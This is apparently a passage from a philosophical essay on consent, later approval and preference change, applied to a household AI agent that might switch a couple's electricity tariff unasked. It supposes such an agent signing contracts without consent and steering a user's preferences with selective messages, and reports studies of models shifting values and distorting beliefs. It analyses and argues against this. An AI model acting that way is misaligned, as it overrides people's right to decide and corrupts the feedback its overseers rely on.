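Autonomy also includes sovereignty, which is having the say over one's own affairs. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner, even after he explains that he knows the risks and wants it anyway. Salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments and makes little difference to his life, but what goes on his dinner is still his decision. Proving that he would choose differently in some other state of mind wouldn't justify his daughter's refusal. Similarly, a dictatorship that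 governed exactly as its subjects' deepest commitments required would still be a dictatorship. Sex is the clearest case. If someone says no, going ahead is wrong, whatever they would have said under other conditions.

Hypothetical consent can sometimes stand in for actual consent when the concern is non-alienation, but not when it is sovereignty. This would explain why relying on hypothetical consent seems sensible in an emergency room but absurd in politics.

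However, a performer who corrects an apparent wrong note in a score may be respecting the composer's sovereignty, because the correction carries out what she decided. The performer can no longer claim this if the composer is there insisting that the note is right. Similarly, an agent could read Ruth's "full by 7 pm" as a slip for "7 am" if everything else she has written points that way, but not after she has said that she meant the evening.

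### What this permits the household agent to do

The new tariff probably doesn't conflict with anything that matters deeply to the couple. The closest thing is Daniel's ability to reach his mother at night, and the reserve is there for that. So if the agent's forecast is right, the switch would not alienate Ruth and Daniel from their own lives. But the contract would be in Ruth's name, which makes it something like the salt, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't change that. Ruth is conscious and in the next room with her phone, so the agent can ask her.

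The agent may also have predicted the answer to the wrong question. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil about a colleague who is away from his office. He would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. Ruth, looking back in the spring, is very like him. She would say yes to "Shall I switch the tariff?" but no to "May I switch it without asking you?", and the agent is about to switch it without asking. Enoch suggests handling such cases by asking what an ideal adviser would want done to the person as they actually are. For many people, an honest prediction of this kind would be that they want the agent to ask.

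Other actions are closer to the emergency room case. Suppose a pipe bursts while the couple are on a flight and can't be reached. If the agent doesn't close the valve, the floor will be ruined by the time they land, and if it does, they can open the valve again when they get home. Their hypothetical consent seems enough to justify closing it. Or suppose Ruth is about to pay a seller who looks fraudulent. The agent could hold the payment for a few minutes while it tells her why, as the bystander holds the man at the bridge until he understands the danger. If she reads the warning and still wants to pay, the agent can no longer justify the delay by claiming that she would agree to it.

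Ruth can also authorise the agent in advance to switch tariffs whenever it expects her to be glad of the change. The agent would then have her actual consent, and would use its prediction only to decide when to switch. Daniel has given no such authority, so her authorisation doesn't settle what the agent may do with his share of the car.

### Estlund on refusals that should not count

A rival theory appeals to what a person ought to have agreed to, whether or not they would have. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, calls this normative consent and uses it to explain authority, the moral power to require people to do things by telling them to. After a plane crash, a flight attendant trying to help the injured orders a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and he refuses. If authority required actual consent, Joe would escape hers by behaving despicably, which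 Estlund finds hard to believe. Consent extracted by threats doesn't count, and he sees no reason why a refusal should always count. In his view, Joe's refusal is null because it is wrong, so Joe has to obey as if he had agreed.

This theory faces an objection much like the Transitivity Argument, since the facts that oblige Joe to agree might be enough by themselves to give the attendant authority. Estlund accepts that the emergency obliges Joe to agree and that this obligation gives the attendant her authority, but he rejects the third step, that the emergency alone would be a sufficient basis for it. Enoch thinks the theory is especially vulnerable to this objection because its hypothetical condition is itself a moral one.

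Whoever is right, normative consent doesn't help the household agent much. Estlund describes a man who has borrowed a friend's car several times and then refuses to lend his own, which he isn't using, for a trip to the cinema. The refusal is wrong, but the friend still may not take the car. By contrast, if a flatmate never agrees to any music, the refusals eventually stop counting. Estlund says he doesn't know the general rule, but he notes that even when a refusal of authority doesn't count, nobody is thereby permitted to interfere with a person's body or property. Signing a contract in Ruth's name is much closer to taking the car. Even if turning down £300 a year would be unfair to Daniel, the agent could not sign if she refused.

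### Approval after the fact

If the couple's hypothetical consent isn't enough, the agent might hope for their actual consent later. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald) described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will eventually see the restrictions were wise. Rosemary Carter turned the idea into a general defence of paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good, in 1977. On her account, people have a right against such interference, but they can give it up by explicitly consenting, either beforehand or afterwards. They can also give it up afterwards by being disposed to consent if someone asks them or tells them some relevant fact. This last condition is very generous to anyone who acts on predictions, because the person never has to say anything, and it makes subsequent consent look much like hypothetical consent.

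Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, objected that if people can give up a right, they have it until they do. Suppose the agent signs in October and Ruth consents in April. She still had the right to choose her own tariff in October, and it is hard to see how consenting in April could change that. In a later book he added that lightning might strike the person before they consented, so whether the interference was justified would depend on chance. He also pointed out that gratitude isn't consent. If a gang knocks out a traveller and he misses a plane that then explodes, he will be glad that it happened, but he won't have given the gang permission.

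Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, agrees about the gratitude but doesn't think it undermines subsequent consent. For him, consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or be compensated, and that doesn't require wanting it. People agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant when they would rather go to their own. He once told a graduate student who had cited his unpublished draft that he didn't mind, although he had never wanted it cited. People can also want something without consenting to it. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, you can be delighted with the outcome and still expect him to pay for the bag.

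Chwang generally responds to objections by arguing that earlier consent has the same problems as later consent. In the lightning case, he says we must decide whether to judge an action by what actually happened or by what the person acting had good reason to expect. If we judge by what happened, chance can upset earlier consent too, since someone might deceive a surgeon into believing that a patient had agreed. If we judge by what the surgeon could reasonably expect, a well-founded expectation of later consent is as safe from lightning as a well-founded belief about earlier consent. He concedes that later consent may be harder to predict in practice.

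This seems a good answer to the lightning, but Ruth's position in April shows how little it helps the agent. She is pleased with the tariff but minds that the agent signed in her name. On Chwang's account, the agent has her gratitude but not her consent. A company that asked users afterwards whether they were satisfied would record the switch as a success. To rely on subsequent consent, the agent would have to predict whether Ruth will waive her complaint about how it acted, and her bills and charging records provide very little evidence of that.

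Courts give later consent almost no weight in criminal cases. Witmer-Rich (2011), in *It's Good to be Autonomous*, looked for exceptions in American and British law and found only a few, in property cases. In a 1908 Georgia case, the state had prosecuted a man for riding someone else's mule without permission. The owner had offered him a choice between a whipping and paying for the animal, and he had paid. The court overturned the conviction, holding that the offence was a private wrong about property, which the owner could forgive.

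Witmer-Rich argues that whether later consent makes sense depends on why consent matters. If it matters because people are the best judges of their own interests, later consent deserves some weight, since people often know more about an event once they have lived through it. If it matters because people are entitled to decide what happens to them, consent after the event comes too late. This fits Enoch's distinction. Ruth's approval in April is good evidence that the tariff suits her, but she still didn't get to decide in October. Her right to decide also wouldn't protect her much if others could set it aside by predicting that she would waive it. Gunderson (2008) argues in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that right-holders would have little protection if they had to wait and see whether consent followed.

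The agent's action is easier to justify if it is easy to undo. If Ruth and Daniel can cancel within a fortnight at no cost, and the agent tells them so straight away, then keeping the contract is a real decision about the rest of the year. But the agent has still decided the first two weeks without asking them, and it has changed which tariff they end up with if they do nothing.

### People who refuse now and would agree later

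Unlike the cases so far, those in Dougherty's *Fickle Consent* involve people who actually say no. Alfred has long wanted an earring and has made an appointment to have his ear pierced. On the morning of the appointment he loses his nerve, as he always does at such moments, and cancels. He will later say that it would have been fine to go ahead. Bethany said last week that a neighbour could cut across her lawn, but she has since withdrawn the offer because she wrongly believes the neighbour took her garden gnome. The neighbour can prove who the real thief is, so Bethany too will later say that crossing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce Alfred's ear or cross Bethany's lawn.

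Dougherty defends the rule that, apart from binding contracts, a person's refusal now outweighs their consent at other times, as long as they are in a fit state to refuse. Other considerations can still override it, for instance if the neighbour is running from a violent mob. He focuses mainly on consent that people gave earlier and then withdrew, and he takes no position on whether future consent exists, but his reasons apply to both. People learn things and change their minds, so they benefit from being able to withdraw permission. The rule is also easy to follow, because anyone standing in front of Alfred can ask him. Memories of what someone agreed to are less reliable, and predictions of what they will agree to are often worse, so a rule that let people act on future consent would lead to many mistakes.

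If Ruth gave the agent permission in January and says no tonight, the agent should leave the tariff alone. The case is harder if the agent expects her to say no tonight but yes in April, and so doesn't ask. It isn't overriding an actual refusal, but only because it avoided giving her the chance to refuse. An agent that treats hypothetical approval as a reason to act should also treat hypothetical refusal as a reason not to.

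A related argument about doctors holds even if Chwang is right that later consent can make an action permissible. A doctor who could have asked a patient beforehand but relies on the patient agreeing afterwards is guessing what the patient will say. She exposes the patient to an unreasonable risk of being treated with disrespect, and she is to blame for taking that risk even if she guesses correctly, much as people blame a drunk driver who hits nobody.

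This argument is stronger for an agent that acts in many homes. Suppose a company lets its agent sign a contract whenever the agent is 90% sure that the customer won't mind, and the agent's estimates are accurate. In a million homes, it would sign 100,000 contracts that people object to, to save each customer a minute. The doctor with the unconscious patient also takes a risk, but she has no better option.

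### The "thank you" theory of psychiatric detention

Psychiatry comes closest to testing these ideas. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what he called a "thank you" theory of involuntary commitment, in which the patient's later gratitude helps to justify detaining and treating them. Laws in many countries rest on a related assumption, that acute illness can prevent people from recognising that they need to be in hospital. If that is right, most of them should agree once the acute phase is over, and researchers can test this by asking them.

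Across earlier studies, the share of patients who looked back on their involuntary admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial ranged from 33% to 81%, according to a review cited in *Coercion in psychiatric care*. Two larger studies followed patients from their first week in hospital. In one, researchers recruited consecutive involuntary patients aged 18 to 65 from 22 hospitals in England and asked them a year later whether their detention had been justified. In the other, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2010) recruited patients in 11 European countries between July 2003 and October 2005 and asked whether they now found it right or wrong that they had been admitted.

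In both studies, patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). The researchers counted any answer above 5 as approval, so the patients who did not approve include some who were neutral.

| | England | 11 European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | 1,570 | 4,651 |
| Interviewed in the first week or so | 778 | 2,326 |
| Interval | 1 year | 3 months |
| Interviewed again | 396 | 1,613, of whom 1,497 answered this question |
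| Called the admission right or justified | 40% | 63% |
| Did not | 60% | 37% |

At one month the European figure was 55%, so approval rose as patients recovered, although somewhat fewer people answered the second time. The English figure does not show that approval later falls, because the two studies asked different patients. At three months the European results ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and differences in the patients' diagnoses, symptoms and circumstances did not explain the gaps between countries.

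Most of the eligible patients never gave a later opinion. In the European study, 728 had absconded or left hospital before the first interview, 771 were too unwell and 826 refused. About three in ten of those interviewed then dropped out. Patients who approved at three months make up about 20% of everyone eligible, and the equivalent for England is 10%. Those would be the approval rates if none of the missing patients had approved. If all of them had, the rates would be about 88% and 85%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who refuse to talk to researchers in a hospital that is detaining them are plausibly less happy about being there than those who agree.

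Even taken at face value, the percentages are a poor basis for assuming that patients will later approve. A psychiatrist who expected every patient to approve would have been wrong about 37 in every 100 who answered at three months, and 60 in every 100 at a year. She might do better if she could predict who would approve, but the studies offer little help with that. Patients who lived alone were more likely to approve in the English study and less likely to in the European one. English patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to call the detention justified later. That could mean that good care leads to approval, or that some people are easier to please throughout. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which probably draws on the same European project, 58% of patients who had received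 medication by force approved of their admission at three months, compared with 65% of the others.

Some of the patients who approved later had never disagreed. In *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a national study from Norway, nearly a third of involuntary patients said after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. Counting such patients as people who changed their minds makes predictions of later approval look more accurate than they are. A proper test would include only patients who objected at the time and measure how many later approved. Treatment may also have produced some of the approval, which raises the separate question of whether that approval should count.

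Calling an admission right also differs from consenting to it in Chwang's sense. A patient can think they needed to be in hospital and still want to complain about how they got there. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a study in which 51% of committed patients said at follow-up that they had been violated as a person during their care. Katsakou, Rose and colleagues (2011) interviewed patients at length for *Psychiatric patients' views on why their involuntary hospitalisation was right or wrong* and found three groups. Some thought their detention was right, because it had kept them safe when they couldn't see that they needed help. Others were ambivalent. The third group thought it was wrong, and objected that the people treating them could have used less coercive means. Many patients in all three groups said they had been unwell.

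The comparison with these patients favours the household agent in one respect. A psychiatrist who detains someone has some reason to trust the patient's later judgement over their present one, since illness may be distorting what they think now. Ruth is well, and though she may be missing a fact about the charger, the agent can tell her that in a sentence. Her judgement tonight is then as good as her judgement in April. The percentages don't apply to the agent, because people are much more likely to be content with an electricity tariff than with being locked in a ward. But the agent's maker would still need to check before relying on predicted thanks. It would have to follow up everyone the agent acted for, including those who stopped using the product, and ask both whether they are glad of the result and whether they mind that the agent didn't ask them.

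## Checking whether the system produced the approval

If Ruth approves of midnight charging in the spring only because she has got used to it, her approval is an induced endorsement, meaning approval that exists because the action, or the system that took it, changed the person.

Approval is evidence that an action was right for someone only if they would have been less likely to approve of a wrong one. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that the new tariff suits the couple. If Ruth would approve of a suitable tariff nine times in ten and an unsuitable one three times in ten, her approval raises the chance that it suits them to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. But people get used to things, and if she would come to approve of an unsuitable tariff eight times in ten, her approval raises the chance only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The agent then learns almost nothing from her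 approval, even though it is just as sincere.

Some approval that an agent brings about should still count. When the agent tells Ruth about the 40% reserve and she changes her mind, the agent has caused the change, but her new opinion is better than her old one. So it matters how the agent changed her mind.

### Learning, growth and transformation

Approval causes the least trouble when it comes from learning a fact. The reserve is real, Ruth could read about it in the charger's manual, and she would go back to her old view if it turned out not to work. Her approval depends on the fact, and it would be the same if Daniel had told her about the reserve.

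Ordinary growth is more gradual. If the couple start cooking after seven to avoid the peak price, they may come to like eating late. Nobody has deceived them, and there is nothing wrong with their new taste. But they would probably have gone on liking early dinners just as much, so their liking late ones is a poor reason to have moved them. (People's preferences also drift without any AI system, so the agent isn't responsible for every change that follows its actions.)

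In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. She also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire, when friends who have already become vampires say they love it. Their enthusiasm is little help in deciding, because they are judging as vampires. Paul concludes that people can't make such choices rationally by imagining which life they would enjoy more, but they can still choose on other grounds, such as whether they want to find out what the new life is like. If Daniel is deciding whether to give up his job to look after his mother, an agent's assurance that "you'll be glad" is as little help as the vampires' enthusiasm, even if the agent is right.

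Elizabeth Harman argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) that expecting to be glad of a choice can fail to justify it, even when the later gladness is reasonable. A teenager who has a baby will love the child and reasonably won't wish she had waited, because then this child would never have existed. But she may still have had good reason to wait. Her gladness depends on her attachment to a child who exists only because of her choice, and she didn't have that attachment when she chose.

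In the household case, an agent might buy the couple a puppy. A year later they would refuse to give up the dog, but this doesn't show that buying it was a good idea, or that the agent should get them another. "I'll be glad I did it" is a much better reason for visiting the dentist, because Ruth's later gladness would come from having healthy teeth, which she already has a reason to want. An agent that predicts someone will be glad should therefore also predict what they will be glad about, and check whether that gives them a reason for the action now.

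### Preferences that fit the available options

The term "adaptive preferences" comes from the philosopher Jon Elster, whose *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster used the term only for preference changes that happen without the person noticing, and called deliberate adjustment "character planning".

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that many supposed examples of adaptive preferences are not adaptive. A fox who gives up on the grapes and eats something duller has settled for second best, and may still think the grapes are sweet. His preference is adaptive only if he now thinks he wouldn't want them even if he could reach them. A fox who finds that the climb is dangerous has only learned the risk of getting the grapes. By the same reasoning, if Ruth takes the new tariff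 because the flat price has become too high, she has picked the better of two options. Her preference has adapted only if she comes to believe she wouldn't want a fully charged car at bedtime even if it were free.

Enoch thinks there is usually something irrational about this, since being unable to reach the grapes is no evidence that they are sour. But he doesn't think this makes the preference any less the fox's own. In an important class of cases, he thinks injustice is what makes a preference less a person's own. He describes a woman who grows up where women commonly underfeed themselves so that their husbands and sons can have more than they need. She prefers to live this way and fully endorses the preference. But the preference reflects a social order that wrongs her, so acting on it does not give her non-alienation, even though her endorsement seems to show that it does. The worse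 the injustice, and the larger its part in forming the preference, the less autonomous the preference is.

The injustice has to shape the preference in the right way, and Enoch admits he can't say exactly what that way is. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano for years and the captive comes to love playing it, that love seems to be the captive's own, because the injustice of holding them there has little to do with how they came to like music.

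Ruth's approval in the spring looks more like the piano case. The agent may have wronged her by signing in her name, but she got used to midnight charging because the car was ready every morning, and she would have got used to it if she had signed herself. It would be different if the agent had quietly cancelled every alternative and she had talked herself into not wanting them. Enoch describes a similar version of the fable, in which Aesop takes away grapes that the fox was entitled to and the fox then stops wanting them.

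None of this allows an agent to override people whose preferences it considers adaptive. Enoch says that the woman in his example keeps her sovereignty, and that refusing to accept her choice may be an attack on it. Taking away the best of someone's bad options without improving the others would also leave that person worse off. A person can later make an adaptive preference their own, perhaps by understanding how they came to have it and endorsing it anyway.

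### Would the person reject it if they knew?

That last possibility resembles a test that the philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991. The test is whether a person would reject a preference if they reflected on how they came to have it. Suppose the agent spends the winter sending Ruth cheerful messages about every pound she could save, and never mentions the frost. By March she wants the tariff. Her preference fails the test if she would be angry to learn how the agent had changed her mind, and would no longer trust that preference. It passes if she wouldn't mind and would say that she needed the encouragement. An agent's maker could run this test cheaply by showing people the record of what the agent sent them.

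The main objection is that whatever formed the preference may also have formed the judgement the person uses in the test. The woman who underfeeds herself might learn exactly how her society taught her to do it and approve of that teaching. By Christman's test she is then autonomous, and Enoch takes this as a reason to reject any account based only on what goes on inside the person. Christman comes close to accepting the result. Carlsmith's example of a brainwashed man who approves of the brainwashing raises the same problem for idealised preferences. If Ruth rejects the preference, the agent therefore has good evidence that something went wrong, but her acceptance would be much weaker evidence that nothing did.

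Enoch's alternative is to look at whether the history was unjust, which requires a view about justice. Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, looks at how the pressure worked. His character Holt never wanted children but has one because their partner and an unjust society push them into it. Raising the child makes Holt pay close attention to it. Games that once seemed dull come to seem like a way to bond, and Holt's preferences change. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective.

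He compares this with someone who agrees to a risky operation because everything in their society, from films to school lessons, has taught them that only a productive life has value. This person is free to make up their own mind but has never met another way of thinking. Pettigrew judges the process by how much room and what resources it leaves people to decide for themselves. An agent that chooses everything Ruth reads about energy is closer to the operation case than to Holt's, even if it never tells her anything false.

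People also have views about how they want their preferences to change, and an agent could ask for these in advance. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls them preference-change preferences and distinguishes them from meta-preferences, which concern what one's preferences should be. Ruth might want to care less about money (a meta-preference) but not want an agent to achieve this by hiding her bank balance. She could tell the agent to give her the facts once and not keep reminding her. She would then be deciding for herself what separates permissible change from manipulation, although an agent with enough influence could change her view of that too.

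Nora Ammann's 2023 essays on what she calls the value change problem take a related approach. She argues that a change in someone's values is legitimate to the extent that they direct it themselves, and illegitimate to the extent that something impairs their ability to direct such changes. For example, a person might legitimately set out to appreciate classical music before they can see what is good about it. On this view, even deep changes can be legitimate, including those an AI system helps with, as long as the person can notice what is happening and stop it.

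In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), Christian Tarsney proposes that a single statement by an AI system is manipulative if it leads someone away from the choice they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with the relevant information and enough time to think about it. This test doesn't require working out what the system intended, which is an advantage because the system may not have intentions in the ordinary sense. By this test, the winter messages were manipulative if, in October, Ruth would have kept the flat price after being told about the frost and given a free evening to think. The test has to use what Ruth would have endorsed in October, because by March the messages had changed her. It also gives no clear answer when someone's choice depends on the order in which they learn the facts, as the couple's did when they weighed a £165 saving against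 the frost.

### Preferences as part of what the agent changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and a new state *s′* follows with some probability. A reward function scores each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total score. In the usual version the reward function never changes.

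Carroll and colleagues add a second part to the state, θ, for the person's state of mind. It covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and moods. The agent's action now affects both parts:

(*s*, θ) → (*s′*, θ′), with probability T(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).

Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), so Ruth can score the same event differently in October and in April. The model doesn't specify which scores should determine the agent's goal, so someone has to choose.

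Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores being shown them at −100, but once he has changed, he scores it at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories at all ten steps earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Changing him is worthwhile by this measure whenever there are more than two steps. They argue that recommender systems which learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

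A small table can show the household's choice. Suppose the agent can do nothing, explain the offer and do as Ruth decides, or use the winter messages to steer her until she cares much more about the bill than about the car. Each version of Ruth scores each whole course of events from 0 to 10. To keep the table small, assume that explaining the offer doesn't change her scores.

| Option | Ruth as she is now | Ruth after steering | The Ruth who exists at the end |
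|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Inform | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Steer | 2 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that goes by the final Ruth's score will steer, because 9 is higher than 7 or 5. It would do so even though the present Ruth thinks this is the worst of the three. (The comparison assumes that a 9 from one Ruth means as much as a 9 from another, which is itself doubtful.)

An agent that went only by what Ruth values now would avoid this and would inform her. But this approach would also hold people to whatever they value at the start. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it would keep showing him conspiracies for ever, because his initial scores favour them. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed those preferences would encourage the patterns, even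 if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

A more cautious rule lets the agent act only if every version of the person scores the action at least as high as doing nothing. Steering fails because the present Ruth gives it 2 and doing nothing 5. Informing passes because the present Ruth gives it 7 and doing nothing 5, while the other Ruth gives it 6 and doing nothing 3. The rule seems to get this case right, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which Ruth is the real one.

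Unfortunately, it tends to make the agent do nothing, because every version of the person has a veto, including versions that the agent could produce but never would. A third Ruth might be so anxious after months of alarming messages that she can't bear to hear about the car's range. If she gives informing 2 and doing nothing 4, the agent may no longer explain the tariff to anyone. Doing nothing always passes, since it can't be worse than itself. If each version independently had a 90% chance of accepting some helpful action, all of them would accept it 35% of the time with ten versions and 12% with twenty. Versions of one person usually agree more often than that, but an extra version can never add to the list of permitted actions and may shorten it. If the agent does nothing, the couple will go on missing a saving that they would have wanted.

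Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also noticed that they could retell Bob's story with the same numbers and make the influence seem welcome. The scores alone are therefore not enough to distinguish education from manipulation. That also requires the history of the change, which is what Christman and Enoch disagree about.

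### Constraints on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, and so they try to limit how. Their agent improves the person's well-being as far as it can tell, subject to several constraints. One is reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole course of events up to a final time *T*, and θ_T the person's preferences at that time. Then

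J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl,

where D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back, and ε_refl is how much dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. D_refl is high if the person would prefer some readily available change to what happened.

An agent can easily satisfy this constraint by steering. The steered Ruth, looking back from θ_T, prefers what happened to either alternative, so her dissatisfaction is low. The constraint protects people from outcomes they will regret, but it doesn't stop an agent from steering them until they no longer regret the outcome.

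A second constraint, bounded influence, is supposed to catch that. It compares the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy, π, with what they would have been under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(*t*) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

Here d is some measure of distance. The agent must keep each Δ(*t*) within a limit δ_max, and the sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period within a budget *B*.

For a simple case, let θ be the weight Ruth gives to saving money, from 0 to 1. Under the baseline it stays at 0.3. The winter messages raise it by 0.1 a month for six months, so the monthly gaps grow from 0.1 to 0.6 and add up to 2.1. With a budget of 1, the agent would break the constraint in the fifth month.

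Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on how fast preferences move, but Δ(*t*) is the gap from the baseline, however long it took to open. With a limit of 0.15, the agent would exceed it in the second month, although Ruth's preferences never moved by more than 0.1 at a time. The sum also keeps growing for as long as a change lasts. If one honest conversation raised her weight to 0.4 for good, it would use up the whole budget in ten months. And because the formula compares averages, it might register no influence from a policy that was equally likely to make her a miser or a spendthrift.

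The baseline matters most. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it could be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. If Ruth's baseline included the supplier's advertising, and the advertising would have moved her just as far, the agent's messages would not count as influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing with no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination, because respecting the baseline would protect the harm.

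They leave open the baseline, the distance measure, the budget and limits, how to find out about dissatisfaction, and which parts of the past count as changeable. They are right that each choice involves a judgement about what is good for people. Until someone makes those choices, the formulas can't show whether a particular agent is acceptable, though using them can make a company say which choices it has made. Another of their constraints, that the agent shouldn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, would be easier to check, but an agent that steers the person with true messages might well satisfy it.

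### Consent when the agent has most of the power

Getting Ruth's consent before influencing her may not protect her, because an agent that can predict her well can also predict how to get a yes. It may know that she agrees to most things on Friday evenings, or that she never reads past the second line. The essay *Consent across power differentials* illustrates this with a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each situation. The babysitter can cause, even by accident, whatever sign they use to check that they are respecting the child's wishes.

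This remains true even if the babysitter is devoted to the child, because they still have to present the options somehow, and they know what each way of presenting them will lead to. The essay raises the possibility that the only real solution is to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and decide jointly. It also argues that agreeing once isn't enough, because people need room to change their minds and to object to things they hadn't foreseen.

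Some of the agent's power over Ruth would be easy to take away. Its maker could decide in advance how and when requests are made, so that the agent can't choose the wording and timing most likely to succeed. Someone with no stake in the answer could write the requests. Ruth could have a record of everything the agent has tried to persuade her of, and a way to undo each change. The agent would still have more power than Ruth, but fewer ways to produce the consent it relies on.

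### Values after a conversation

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment suggesting that language models can have the unintended effect of shifting what people say they value. In the experiment, 200 adults in the United States each read three real dilemmas that people had posted online, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. After each dilemma, they wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values.

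For the second dilemma only, 150 of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, for up to about ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people think and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The main measure was the weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the weight they gave to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Individual answers ran from 1 to 6.

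| Model | Shift towards personal values, relative to the readers | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

These effects are small to medium, and they didn't last. People spent about six minutes on a third dilemma without any AI, and afterwards the differences from the readers were between −0.06 and 0.08. Most of the shift came from people giving more weight to values such as success and influence, while their concern for others hardly fell. How much they liked or trusted the model didn't reliably predict how much they shifted, so asking users whether they trust an agent would be a poor way to find out who has been influenced.

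The people who talked to a model also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the summary, so the extra time may explain part of the effect. And they were advising strangers, which may differ from deciding about one's own life. Still, if the agent talks the tariff over with Ruth and asks for her decision straight away, the conversation may affect her answer. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that a short break could remove much of this effect, but a break wouldn't help if the agent talks to her every day.

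### Regret and continued belief in real use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used Anthropic's own models to classify the conversations so that researchers didn't read the raw text. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, or lead them to hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. They called this disempowerment potential because a single conversation rarely shows what happened next.

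Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the model might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Users had usually asked the model to confirm a suspicion, judge a partner or write a message, and it did so.

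A few conversations showed signs that something had actually gone wrong, and whether people regretted it matters for anyone who relies on later approval. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, people had acted in ways that didn't seem to fit their values. Many had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the model, and often regretted it at once. One summary includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another 0.048%, or about 720, people had taken on false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of them. Most of these people expressed no regret and continued to hold the beliefs.

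One would expect this if regret depends on the values and beliefs that the influence left unchanged. Someone who sends an out-of-character message still has their own values and can see that the message doesn't fit them, but someone whose beliefs have changed judges the result by the new beliefs. So the more thoroughly a system changes a person, the less likely they are to complain.

Ratings showed a similar split. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people seemed to have taken on false beliefs. Conversations in which people had acted against their values got a lower share, partly because the classifier looked for expressions of regret when identifying them. A company that trained its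 agent on ratings would get little warning about the first two groups. In a separate test with 360 invented prompts, a standard model of user preferences, of the kind that companies use in training, neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

The study could detect regret only if someone came back to the same conversation and expressed it, so the true numbers are probably higher. It also could not show what the same people would have believed without the model. Some may have already believed the conspiracy theory and become slightly more convinced of it.

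### Measuring how much of the approval the agent caused

A company could use a comparison group to measure how much of the approval comes from living with the change. Suppose it recruits 2,000 households for a trial, gives them the same facts about the tariff, and moves half of them, chosen at random, to midnight charging. Six months later, it asks everyone which arrangement they would choose. If 80% of the households that switched choose midnight charging, and 55% of the others do, then living with midnight charging accounts for 25 of the 80 percentage points.

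Some of those 25 points may come from learning, since the households that switched have found out whether a 40% reserve is enough. The company could tell the other households what those households found, then ask again. If the other households' figure rises to 75%, most of the gap came from a difference in information, and the approval of the households that switched is better evidence than it first seemed. If it stays at 55%, the gap more likely comes from habit or from something the agent did.

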